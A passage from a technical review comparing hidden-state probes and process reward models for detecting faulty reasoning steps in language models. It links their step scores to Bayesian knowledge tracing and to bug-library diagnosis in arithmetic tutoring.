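The probe is also faster, though the difference in speed is much smaller than the difference in size. It took 13 or 14 seconds to score 500 solutions, including the time to extract the hidden states. The two Qwen PRMs in the first table, which have more than 700 times as many parameters, took 34 and 37 seconds. Some other PRMs took more than five minutes, but Ni and colleagues attribute part of the variation to differences in software.

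### Choosing among traces and guiding the search

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N complete traces and a scorer picks one. Ni and colleagues used ten traces per problem, or five for planning. A single attempt by Qwen3-8B was correct 59.8% of the time on average over the eight sets. The best PRMs raised this to 61.5%, and the four probes raised it to between 61.9% and 62.8%. For 75.8% of problems, at least one trace was correct, so every scorer missed most of the possible gain.

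On Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, the best PRM reached 63.0% and ReProbe 60.6%. Scoring each trace by the model's own probability for it, which requires no training, also reached 60.6%.

Beam search uses the scores while the model is still reasoning. The system keeps five unfinished traces, has the model write five next steps for each, scores all 25 and keeps the best five. On seven of the sets, the best probe reached 76.6% and the better of two PRMs reached 71.6%, compared with 67.6% for a single attempt. But on one of the seven, a standard set of competition problems, every scorer's beam search did worse than a single attempt, with the best reaching 90.3% compared with 92.4%.

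The four probes also ranked differently in each experiment. The version with attention features and DeepSeek-R1 labels was the worst of the four at detecting faulty steps, the best at choosing among complete traces, and the worst in beam search, where it fell below both PRMs. The differences between versions may be largely noise, and anyone choosing one in advance should expect results below the best figure in each experiment.

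### Combining a probe with a PRM

If probes and PRMs miss different errors, using both should help. Ni and colleagues combined the scores from a PRM and the attention version of the probe by fitting a logistic regression on 200 questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the combination reached a PR-AUC of 0.613 on competition problems, compared with 0.586 for the PRM alone and 0.529 for the probe alone. It beat both on all three mathematics sets, with either PRM, though the gains were modest, between 0.008 and 0.061.

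Running the probe on every step and calling the PRM only when the probe's error score exceeds a threshold takes less computation. On the competition problems, a threshold of 0.3 matched the PRM's PR-AUC of 0.585 and skipped 56% of its evaluations. On undergraduate proofs, the same threshold gave a PR-AUC of 0.234, worse than either detector alone, and matching the PRM required a threshold of 0.1. The computation saved is also probably less than 56%, because a PRM has to process all the earlier steps to score a later one.

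### The same judge in training and testing

DeepSeek-R1 labelled all the test steps for Qwen3-8B and the training steps for two of the four probes. Those two probes could therefore score well by learning DeepSeek-R1's mistakes, but this doesn't seem to explain the results, since the probes trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels did slightly better on average.

Both judges followed the same instructions, which asked whether each step was logically correct and relevant, and both saw the reference solution. All four probes therefore learned the definition of a faulty step that the test used, while the PRMs had learned from labels with other definitions. This match may explain some of the probes' lead. Yeadon and colleagues also found that judges that see the correct answer tend to rely on it, and a probe can pick up that tendency from its labels.

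Ni and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human annotators on 95% of about 17,000 competition-mathematics steps, and on 87% to 99% of steps in six other sets. Agreement was lowest on the undergraduate proofs. About 82% of Qwen3-8B's steps there were labelled correct, so a judge that approved every step would have agreed with people nearly as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. The results on proofs are therefore weak evidence for or against any detector, while those on science questions, where agreement was 99%, are much more reliable. With human labels for the whole test, researchers could determine how much of the probes' lead is real.

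### One probe for each model

A PRM can score text from any model, but each model needs its own probe, trained on its own labelled traces. Ni and colleagues argue that this is practical for a few widely used models, but it is less practical for someone who wants to compare many models or updates one often.

Closely related models might be able to share a probe. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified a small set of neurons (single entries of the hidden state) that track how likely the model is to succeed. These neurons transferred well between models fine-tuned from the same base. But they predict success, and a probe for faulty steps may depend on features that fine-tuning changes more.

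The model changes throughout training, so a fixed probe may become outdated. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) deals with this by training its estimator of expected reward alongside the model. Probes also need access to hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT can learn from logits alone, which some companies provide.

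## Combining step scores over time with Bayesian knowledge tracing

A probe scores one step at a time, so deciding whether to trust a whole trace requires combining the scores. The minimum and the product, two common ways to combine PRM scores, ignore the order of the steps. An alarm at step 2 followed by ten steps without one counts as much as an alarm at the last step. Tutoring programs have a similar problem with students, who sometimes guess right or make careless mistakes. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) handles this by updating its estimate of the student's mastery after every response.

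### How BKT updates its estimate

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe an early version, built for a successor to the Lisp Tutor. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the method in full. The tutor's designers divide a subject into small rules, such as "to solve aX = b for X, divide both sides by a". In the model, a student either knows a rule or doesn't, and can learn it but never forget it. Each rule has four parameters:

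- Initial mastery (L₀) is the probability that the student already knows the rule before first using it in the tutor.
- Learning (T) is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
- Guess (g) is the probability of a right response from a student who doesn't know the rule.
- Slip (s) is the probability of a wrong response from a student who does.

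Let L be the current estimate of mastery. After a right response, Bayes' theorem gives

M = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

and after a wrong response it gives

M = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

The student may also have learned the rule during the attempt, so the new estimate is

L(new) = M + (1 − M)T

Suppose initial mastery is 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1, and the first response is right. The probability that the student knows the rule and doesn't slip is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of a lucky guess is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. That makes M = 0.27/0.41 = 0.66, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.69. If the next response is wrong, M falls to 0.22 and the chance of learning raises it to 0.30, almost exactly where it began. Three right responses in a row would have raised the estimate from 0.3 to 0.69, then 0.92, then 0.98.

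### Mastery in the programming tutor

The programming tutor counted a rule as mastered once the estimated probability that the student knew it reached 0.95. In each section of the course, students first solved a fixed set of problems and then got extra ones until every rule had reached the threshold. The researchers had already fitted the parameters to data from a representative group of students. The tutor adjusted them for each student by multiplying the odds of each parameter by a personal weight. For example, a weight of 2 turns a learning probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, into odds of 2 to 9, which is a probability of 0.18.

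In a 1995 study that Corbett and colleagues summarise, 25 students worked through five sections, solving 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. They then averaged 88%, 81% and 81% on three tests, against predictions of 94%, 89% and 86%. Individual students' predicted and actual scores correlated poorly on the easy first test (0.24) and fairly well on the last (0.66).

Of these students, 56% reached the level of an A grade, compared with 24% of a group of 21 who did only the required problems. But the second group practised much less, so the comparison shows that extra practice helped but doesn't show that BKT was good at choosing it.

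Corbett and his colleagues later concluded that the predictions were too high because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. The tutor displayed its estimates in a "skill meter", so a student could learn to pick whichever programming operator the meter had not yet ticked off. BKT would count the response as right, but the trick is useless in a test. The overestimate was largest for students with the weakest factual knowledge, with a correlation of −0.63. Loss of motivation was an unlikely cause, because the students who fell short of their predictions spent longer on the test than the more successful ones. Forgetting was also unlikely, because the overestimate was no larger for material learned earlier.

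In high schools, which had less time, the mathematics tutors moved students on after a maximum number of problems. At the main Pittsburgh site, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before reaching that limit. Students at neighbouring computers also helped each other, which makes the estimates less valid because a right response may reflect someone else's knowledge.

### Parameters that predict well but mislead

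Because mastery is hidden, researchers usually choose the parameters that best predict students' responses. Beck and Chang (2007) showed in *Identifiability* that this can leave the estimate of mastery undetermined. The table shows three of their hypothetical models, all with a learning parameter of 0.1 and a slip of 0.05. The last two columns follow from the parameters.

| Model | Initial mastery | Guess | Right responses at 1st and 10th opportunity | Mastery at 10th opportunity |
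|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.00 | 53%, 79% | 83% |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53%, 79% | 75% |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53%, 79% | 62% |

The last model resembles those for Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which listens to children read aloud. The model's guess parameter is high because the speech recogniser often accepts misread words. A student needs 24 practice opportunities to reach 95% mastery under the first model and 32 under the last, so the parameters affect how long a tutor keeps a student practising.

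The predictions match because the average share of right responses at opportunity n is

(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

Guess and initial mastery appear only in the product (1 − s − g)(1 − L₀), which is about 0.42 in all three models. The average curve therefore determines only three quantities, too few to fix four parameters. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* attributes the problem to this averaged form of BKT, not to the full model, which updates on each response.

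*The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) argues that Beck and Chang had not found a true identifiability problem. Individual sequences of responses contain information that the averages lose. In the table's first model, nobody guesses right, so a student who gets the first response right must know the rule and has a 95% chance of getting the next one right. The same chance is 74% in the second model and 58% in the third. Researchers could tell the three models apart with enough sequences.

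Even so, estimates from real data can be badly wrong. Beck and Chang fitted BKT to about 1.95 million words read by 360 children, treating each of 3,532 different words as a skill. They fitted the model with and without plausible prior distributions for the parameters. The priors hardly changed predictive accuracy on children outside the training data, raising the AUROC from 0.614 to 0.620. But without them, some of the estimates of learning were absurd. That fit implied that children would need 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist", compared with 24, 16 and 15 when priors were used.

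Parameters can also take values that are inconsistent with what they represent. If slip and guess add up to more than 1, the model gives students who know the rule a lower chance of answering correctly than students who don't, so a correct answer lowers the estimate of mastery. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) proposes limits on the parameters to avoid problems in fitting them.

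Another weakness of standard BKT is that each rule's slip and guess probabilities are the same for every response. *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* (Baker, Corbett and Aleven, 2008) instead estimates them from the context of each response. If a student has just seen a strong hint, for instance, the chance of a right response without mastery might be 0.5 instead of 0.2. In the earlier example, the first right response would then raise the estimated probability of mastery from 0.3 to only 0.49, not 0.69.

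### Neural and language-model tracers

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) replaces BKT's four parameters with a recurrent neural network, which learns from many students' response sequences to predict a student's next response. Such networks predict responses accurately but don't estimate what the student knows. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019) added a method that infers this estimate from the predictions. The estimates from DKT and another neural model correlated better with a later test than BKT's did, although they are harder to explain.

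Researchers have also tried to improve BKT while keeping its structure. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* (2024) rebuilds BKT from neural-network components and extends it to address two limitations. The original model treats students as alike in general ability, and it requires experts to specify which skill each problem needs. The extensions also make BKT more accurate.

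General-purpose language models have done worse than specialised tracers. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on responses from an online learning platform. The models predicted 40 responses per student from the earlier ones. Most were tested on 1,600 students, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested on only 200 because of a daily limit on requests. DKT was 71.8% accurate, and two tracers built on attention, the mechanism used in language models, reached 72.7% and 72.8%. GPT-4o-mini reached 58.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, no better than predicting that every response would be right. A language model with 1 billion parameters reached 71.0% after fine-tuning on student data, so the training data probably mattered more than the type of model.

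The specialised tracers had fewer than a million parameters. Making 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 a year with these tracers and between $1,230 and $24,741 a year with the language models. The comparison did not include BKT, and the language models it used are small and old by late-2026 standards, so it doesn't show how a frontier model would perform.

### From mastery to derailment

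The same method can combine a probe's scores. In this invented example, a trace is "derailed" once its reasoning depends on an uncorrected error. Each new step has a 5% chance of derailing a sound trace, and a derailed trace never recovers. The probe raises an alarm on 70% of steps in a derailed trace and on 10% of steps in a sound one.

The order of the calculation changes slightly. A student learns after responding, but a model derails while writing the step that the probe scores, so the chance of derailing comes first. If D was the probability of derailment after the previous step, the probability before seeing the new score is

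P = D + (1 − D) × 0.05

and after an alarm it becomes

D(new) = 0.7P / [0.7P + 0.1(1 − P)]

Without an alarm, 0.3 and 0.9 replace 0.7 and 0.1.

At the first step, P is 0.05. An alarm raises the probability of derailment to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.095) = 27%, so most alarms at this step are false. At the second step, the further 5% risk raises the probability to 31% before the probe gives its score. It then rises to 76% if the probe raises another alarm, or falls to 13% if it doesn't.

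The strength of the evidence is easier to see in odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds of derailment by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each step without an alarm divides them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. In a long trace without alarms, the probability of derailment settles at 2.6%, where the new risk at each step offsets the reduction from seeing no alarm.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed risk of derailing at each step. If that risk were 1%, an alarm at the first step would mean a 7% chance of derailment. If it were 20%, the same alarm would mean a 64% chance. A running estimate like this one, which engineers call a filter, would therefore respond too weakly to alarms on hard problems if its rates came from easy ones.

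Researchers can avoid most of the trouble that Beck and Chang had by having people or a model judge label which prefixes are derailed, then counting how often the probe raises an alarm among derailed prefixes and among the rest. If they instead fit these alarm rates to unlabelled probe scores, they will be estimating a hidden condition only from its effects, as tutors do, and implausible parameters may fit as well as sensible ones.

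Later scores can also help locate the error. After the first alarm in the example, there is a 27% chance that the trace derailed at step 1. After the second alarm, that chance rises to 66%, with a 9% chance that the trace derailed at step 2 and a 24% chance that it is still sound. BKT doesn't normally revise its estimates for earlier steps, because a tutor only needs to know what the student can do now.

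Kim and colleagues' method, latent veracity inference, also labels all the steps of a trace together. But it needs the known final answer, so it can't label an unfinished trace.

### Where the transfer breaks down

A student who hasn't mastered a skill will keep making mistakes with it, so every response is evidence about mastery. But a trace can derail with one bad step and then continue with valid ones. In the pencil trace from the introduction, 52 − 27 = 35 is the only locally invalid step. Suppose a flawless detector of local validity flags only that step. With the rates above, the filter's estimate would be 2% after step 1, 33% after step 2, 16% after step 3 and 8% at the end, even though the final answer is wrong. To work with this filter, the probe must learn to recognise that a step is in a derailed trace, even when the step itself is valid.

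The filter also treats each score as independent evidence. BKT assumes that once we know whether the student has mastered the skill, one response doesn't help predict the next. But the hidden states at step 6 depend on all the text in steps 1 to 5, so an odd phrase in step 1 that causes a false alarm might cause another at step 2. Suppose that after one false alarm, the chance of another on the next sound step is 50% instead of 10%. Two alarms in a row would then mean a 38% chance of derailment instead of 76%. A probe that already takes earlier steps into account when scoring the current one creates a similar problem, because the filter counts the same evidence twice.

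Recovery is easier to handle. Models often notice and correct their mistakes, so we can give a derailed trace a chance r of recovering at each step:

P = D(1 − r) + (1 − D) × 0.05

Allowing for recovery matters most after a run of alarms. After five in a row, a filter with a 20% chance of recovery at each step needs two quiet steps before its estimate falls below 50%. The filter without recovery needs seven, because under its assumptions those quiet steps can occur only if the probe keeps missing the derailment or all five alarms were false.

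### A learned score for the whole prefix

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead train a network on labelled traces to judge the reasoning so far. They use "hallucination" to mean incorrect or unsupported reasoning. They give each sentence a step label, which records whether the sentence itself introduces an error, and a prefix label, which records whether the reasoning up to that point is in a faulty state. In the pencil trace, step 3 would be labelled sound as a step but part of a faulty prefix.

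They collected about 8,200 usable traces, with 202,000 steps, from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was told whether each final answer was right, labelled them. The researchers then discarded traces whose last prefix was labelled faulty although the answer was right, or sound although it was wrong. They also discarded traces whose labels switched from faulty to sound at an incorrect step after a long faulty stretch, or from sound to faulty at a correct step after a long sound stretch. Human experts reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

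Because of the rule about the last prefix, the final score predicts whether the answer is right. If two mistakes in the pencil trace had cancelled out to give 5, the last prefix would still have had to count as sound. Yeadon and colleagues also found that judges who know the answer tend to rely on it. Discarding inconsistent traces may have made the test easier too, since difficult cases are more likely to get inconsistent labels.

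To represent a step, Lu and colleagues average the hidden states of its tokens, giving later tokens more weight. Token j of a step with n tokens gets a weight proportional to

exp((j − 1)/(n − 1))

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. In a three-token step, the shares are 19%, 31% and 51%. The reason for the weighting is that later tokens depend on earlier ones and so contain a fuller summary of the step. The researchers leave out the tokens of earlier steps. In an average over the whole prefix, the twentieth of twenty equally long steps would contribute only 5%, and an error in it would be hard to see.

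On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the AUROC for faulty steps to 0.878, from 0.823 with an average over the whole prefix. Using just the last token of the current step gave 0.855, so most of the gain came from looking only at the current step. Using 32 statistics about the model's token probabilities instead of hidden states gave 0.747. The choice of layer mattered little. The middle layers were best, at about 0.88, but layer 2 still reached 0.827.

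The table shows the main results for the three models.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled faulty | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Step score, AUROC | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Step score, accuracy | 80.4% | 78.7% | 92.7% |
| Prefix score over all steps, AUROC | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
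| Prefix score at the last step, AUROC | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |
| Prefix score at the last step, accuracy | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |

Some of the accuracies look better than they are because the classes are uneven. Approving every one of the DeepSeek model's steps would be 86.3% accurate, and predicting that every Llama answer is wrong would be 73.5% accurate, only 4.5 points less than the prefix score. The 87.5% accuracy on the DeepSeek model's answers is a much stronger result because right and wrong answers are almost equally common there.

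On Llama, the prefix score's AUROC is much lower at the last step than over all steps. One likely reason is that late prefixes are more often faulty than early ones, so a probe can rank prefixes fairly well across a whole trace just by detecting how far the reasoning has gone. This doesn't help when only last-step prefixes are compared.

### Weak detection early in the trace

The probe missed most errors early in a trace, when a warning would help most. Lu and colleagues divided Llama's traces into thirds, and the probe caught only 31% to 34% of faulty steps in the first third but more than 80% in the last. Precision stayed at about 75% throughout. The probe was better at ranking early steps than late ones, with AUROC falling from about 0.89 to 0.82, but it missed early errors because their scores rarely passed the fixed threshold of 0.5. Errors are rarer early in a trace, which tends to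 keep a probe's scores low. A lower threshold there would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

These results also show why a filter shouldn't use the same rates throughout a trace. The probe's accuracy was about 89% on early steps and 74% on late ones. Together with its precision and recall, this implies that roughly 14% of early steps and 56% of late ones were faulty, and that the probe raised false alarms on about 2% of sound early steps and a third of sound late ones. An early alarm would therefore multiply the odds that a step is faulty by about 18, and a late one by only 2.4. These estimates are rough, partly because the paper's early F1 score is lower than its precision and recall imply, but the difference between early and late alarms is large. Baker and colleagues addressed the same problem in modeling students by letting the slip and guess rates vary with context.

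### Why the prefix score is not a Bayesian filter

The prefix predictor receives the current step's hidden-state summary and step score, and outputs the probability that the reasoning so far is faulty. It doesn't explicitly model the chance that the reasoning derails or recovers, and it doesn't receive its own previous estimate. It can account for earlier steps only because the hidden states depend on them.

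Training matches the score to the prefix labels, with extra weight on the last step. A second term penalises the predictor for ignoring an alarm. If the step score c is higher than the prefix score p, the penalty is

(c − p)² × c²

and otherwise it is zero. With a step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.4, the penalty is 0.20. With scores of 0.5 and 0, the gap is just as wide but the penalty is only 0.06, so weak alarms have less influence.

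Averaged over all steps, the prefix score's AUROC was at most 0.013 higher than that of a simple probe on the average of all the hidden states so far. At the last step it was 0.115 higher on Llama but only 0.024 and 0.008 higher on the other two models. Lu and colleagues see a larger advantage in how the score responds to change. The simple probe did substantially worse on measures such as how many steps pass before the score reflects an error and how long an alarm lasts after the reasoning has recovered.

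In their example traces, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. They attribute this to hallucination itself, which they interpret as building up and then being hard to remove. The training penalty may be part of the cause, because it pushes the prefix score up when the step score is higher but never pulls it down when the step score is lower. Retraining the predictor without the penalty, or with one that works in both directions, would show how much of the slow recovery comes from the model's reasoning.

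Their comparisons don't include a Bayesian filter running on the same step scores, so it's unclear how much the learned predictor improves on one. A filter would probably be the better choice when labels are scarce, since it needs only a few rates and a developer can raise the risk of derailment by hand for harder problems. With thousands of labelled traces, a learned predictor can account for the dependence between steps that makes a simple filter overconfident.

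## Naming the error: bug libraries and misconception detection in tutoring

We can know that a model has probably derailed without knowing what kind of mistake it made. Tutoring researchers have tried to name students' mistakes since the 1970s. They began with children's subtraction, where a few wrong answers can be enough to identify the faulty procedure behind them.

### Diagnosing a subtraction bug

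The wrong subtraction in the pencil trace, 52 − 27 = 35, fits a bug researchers call Smaller-From-Larger, in which the child takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. It also fits Borrow-No-Decrement, in which the child borrows ten for the units column but forgets to take it from the tens. The units are then 12 − 7 = 5, and the tens are still 5 − 2 = 3.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller-From-Larger | Borrow-No-Decrement |
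|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 64 − 19 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 83 − 46 | 37 | 43 | 47 |

The first two problems can't show which bug a child has. If the units digits are t on top and b below, Smaller-From-Larger gives b − t and Borrow-No-Decrement gives 10 + t − b. These are equal only when b is 5 more than t, as it is in both problems. Only 5 of the 45 digit pairs that require borrowing differ by 5, so most borrowing problems would separate the bugs. On the third problem, Smaller-From-Larger gives 43 and Borrow-No-Decrement gives 47.

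BUGGY, a program that Brown and Burton described in *Diagnostic models for procedural bugs in basic mathematical skills* (1978), breaks subtraction into small procedures and stores faulty versions alongside the correct ones. Running subtraction with a faulty version produces the answers that a student with that bug would give. Researchers can then compare these with a real student's answers. Brown and Burton tested the approach on 20,000 test items from 1,300 students.

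Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, automated the analysis. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports that researchers used it on the work of thousands of students and found 76 subtraction bugs. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. A catalogue of such bugs is called a bug library.

In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required a bug to reproduce all of a student's answers on a test, digit for digit, before adding it to the library, so a match was unlikely to be a coincidence. After several thousand tests, they could account for "a substantial number of student errors" and were finding few new bugs. The remaining errors included accidental slips.

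A bug is also more specific than a missing skill. If we know only that a student hasn't mastered borrowing across a zero, we can predict that the student will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. If we know that the student has the bug Borrow-Across-Zero, which skips the zero and borrows from the next column, we can also predict the wrong answer, 98.

### Students with several bugs

VanLehn gives the example of a student whose test shows two bugs. Borrow-Across-Zero explains answers such as 7002 − 239 = 4873, but not 34 − 14 = 24, which requires no borrowing. That answer comes from a second bug, Diff-N-N=N, in which the student writes the repeated digit instead of zero when the two digits in a column are equal.

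Combinations of bugs make diagnosis much harder. A library of 76 bugs contains 2,850 possible pairs and 70,300 possible sets of three, and many of these will give the same answers on a short test. Some combinations are also more common than the frequencies of the individual bugs suggest. Brown and VanLehn report that Borrow-From-Zero occurs alone much more often than Borrow-Across-Zero does, but Borrow-Across-Zero occurs much more often in combination with Diff-0-N=N, a bug in which 0 − 7 gives 7.

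One bug can also hide another, which *MADLab* (Scott, 1995) calls masking. For example, a student with Smaller-From-Larger never borrows, so no subtraction test can show whether that student would borrow correctly across a zero. If a tutor corrects the first bug, a second may appear that seems new but was there all along.

When students can approach a task in many ways, it may be hard to identify the cause of a wrong result from the result alone. PROUST, a program from the 1980s that finds bugs in beginners' computer programs, therefore first reconstructs the student's goals and plans, then matches them to the code and looks for errors where the two differ. The same difficulty arises with free-form reasoning traces, because whether a line is wrong can depend on the plan it belongs to.

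### Why some bugs occur and others don't

A bug library lists faulty procedures without explaining them. Brown and VanLehn called theirs an "ad hoc theory of bugs" because they had deliberately described the bugs in a language flexible enough to express almost anything. They developed repair theory to try to derive the bugs from a few principles.

In the theory, a student following an incomplete procedure reaches an impasse, where the next action is impossible. The student then improvises a small repair and carries on, whereas a computer program would stop. Suppose a child who doesn't know how to borrow has to subtract 27 from 52. The child tries to take 7 from 2 and gets stuck. The table shows the bugs that result from four possible repairs.

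| Repair | Resulting bug | Answer to 52 − 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the column | Blank-Instead-of-Borrow | 3 followed by a blank |
| Give up on the problem | Doesn't-Borrow | None |
| Swap the two digits | Smaller-From-Larger | 35 |
| Count down from 2 until nothing is left | Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | 30 |

Some bugs arise without a repair, because the child never reaches an impasse. In Borrow-No-Decrement, the child doesn't know that borrowing reduces the next column, but not knowing this never makes a step impossible.

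The repairs are local, so the student can't look ahead to see whether a repair will cause trouble later. "Critics" then reject repairs that look wrong immediately, such as one that leaves a blank inside the answer. The theory must also avoid producing "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts think no student would use them. One example is borrowing correctly from a zero but not from any other digit. To exclude it, Brown and VanLehn assume that students can't be missing a general rule if they still know its special case.

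The theory generates 33 procedures from one version of correct subtraction. When Brown and VanLehn first tested it in September 1979, 16 of these were known bugs. Three months later the number was 21, because they had found more of the predicted bugs in students' work. Of the other 12 procedures, one was correct, one was a star-bug and 10 had not been observed.

These discoveries are good evidence for the theory, but it explains only 21 of the 89 bugs then in the library. Brown and VanLehn could raise the total to 43 by letting impasses occur under nine extra conditions. They left this extension out of the theory because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data.

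VanLehn later traced some of the gaps in students' procedures to their lessons. Textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the column next to the units is also the leftmost. A student could reasonably conclude from these examples that one always borrows from the leftmost column. In a sample of 375 students with bugs, six had this bug.

### Bugs that change from one test to the next

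Students' bugs, unlike those in computer programs, come and go over short periods, often without any teaching in between, and sometimes change in the middle of a test. Repair theory predicted one form of this, called bug migration, before researchers had observed it. A student whose gap in knowledge hasn't changed keeps reaching the same impasse but may choose a different repair each time.

The theory also restricts which bugs can replace each other in this way. Smaller-From-Larger could become Zero-Instead-of-Borrow, because both repair the same impasse, but it should not become Borrow-No-Decrement, which doesn't involve one. How long a bug lasts depends on how long the student remembers the repair. A student who remembers it only for the length of a test may show a different bug a few days later, while one who memorises it may have the same bug for months. A student who keeps inventing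 new repairs will seem to make random mistakes.

In 1980, Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotal evidence of bug migration, in which one bug replaces another within a short time. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that his 1982 study confirmed this happens with some bugs. Some of the changes could also come from masking, in which one bug hides another that the student already had.

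Some current researchers describe misconceptions as much more stable. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) call this stability a key finding of the literature, citing a study in which middle-school students' understanding of fractions predicted their mathematics achievement years later. That study shows that weak understanding lasts, but it doesn't show that a student keeps using the same faulty procedure. Both views could be right if the gap in knowledge persists while the student's repair changes.

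### Whether a diagnosis helps the student

Building a bug library takes a lot of work, which is only worthwhile if students learn more when a tutor knows their bug. Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) tested this with human tutors and linear equations in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*. Some tutors identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong, while others retaught the correct procedure regardless of the error. Both groups of students did better than a group that got no help, but neither did better than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that reteaching seems to work as well as diagnosis when the original teaching was mainly about rules and procedures.

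Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, replied with an experiment using SUMIT, an arithmetic program that can diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four basic operations. He divided a class of nine-year-olds into two groups with similar scores on a subtraction test. Both groups used SUMIT for two half-hour sessions and then took an equivalent test. After a mistake, one group's version gave a brief diagnosis, such as a reminder about a carried 1. The other group's version displayed "Bad luck, please try again" and explained the correct method only after three errors or when the child asked.

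Average scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The number of bugs did fall significantly more with diagnosis. Most of the benefit came from a few children with low initial scores, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to full marks.

Nicolson suggests several reasons why his result differed from the earlier one. His diagnoses were short, whereas the algebra tutors' explanations were long and left less time for reteaching. He had also based his diagnoses on mistakes that children had made with an earlier version of the program. Stronger students may also need only to be told that they made a mistake, because they can work out the cause themselves.

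The two studies also compared diagnosis with different alternatives. Sleeman and colleagues used an explanation of the correct method, while Nicolson mostly used a bare signal that something was wrong, which is easier to improve on. His experiment therefore doesn't show that SUMIT's diagnoses would help more than an immediate explanation of the correct step. Together, the studies suggest that naming the error helps some weaker students more than only marking it, and that explaining the correct step may work just as well as naming the error.

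This support is weaker than researchers often suggest when they argue for diagnosis. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that teaching aimed at misconceptions produces larger gains than repeating correct procedures, but they cite Brown and Burton's paper, which is about diagnosing bugs.

### Matching conversations to a list of misconceptions

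Current systems can diagnose students from conversations as well as from answers. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, built one for Eedi, which runs an online learning platform. The system receives a multiple-choice question, the student's answer and the student's conversation with a human tutor. It then works in three stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of the likely misconception.
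2. A smaller model converts this description and every label in a list of misconceptions into vectors, and retrieves the labels whose vectors are most similar.
3. A language model reranks the retrieved labels by meaning, and the system chooses the first.

The data consist of 922 conversations with 546 different labels from tutors, so most labels occur only once. Mitton and colleagues kept all conversations with the same label together when splitting the data, so no misconception in the test set appeared in training. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model performed best overall. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the whole list of labels and asked to choose, it was worse than simple keyword matching at ranking the right label first. It did much better within the three-stage system, where its reranking moved the correct label up to first place in 73 of 229 cases.

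The system's mistakes often sound plausible. In one case, the tutor labelled the student's error as mistaking the gradient of a line for the point where it crosses the vertical axis, but the system diagnosed it as mistaking the gradient for the horizontal change. The two descriptions have similar wording, but they describe different mathematical errors that call for different help.

Another example has the same problem as the 52 − 27 one. A student answers 14 when asked for 7². The tutor labels the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labels it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Either would give 14, and the conversation doesn't show which is right, because the tutor quickly explains that 7² means 7 × 7. Asking for 7³ would have helped, since a student who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21.

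Many of the labels are also too vague to test in this way. "Does not understand the term multiple" doesn't predict any particular answer, whereas a bug in BUGGY predicts every digit of the student's answer. The tutors rated how likely each student was to have the misconception, and the researchers kept only cases rated 75% or 100%. The results therefore don't show how the system would handle a student whose error was a slip or had no clear cause.

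### Faulty rules that a program can run

MalruleLib returns to BUGGY's idea of representing a misconception as a procedure that a program can run. It contains 101 faulty rules from 67 sources in education research, including Borrow-No-Decrement under another name. Each rule comes with templates for generating problems, 498 in all, and the program can produce both the correct working and the working of a student who follows the faulty rule. The templates choose numbers for which the faulty rule affects the working, so a problem for a borrowing error always requires borrowing in the right column.

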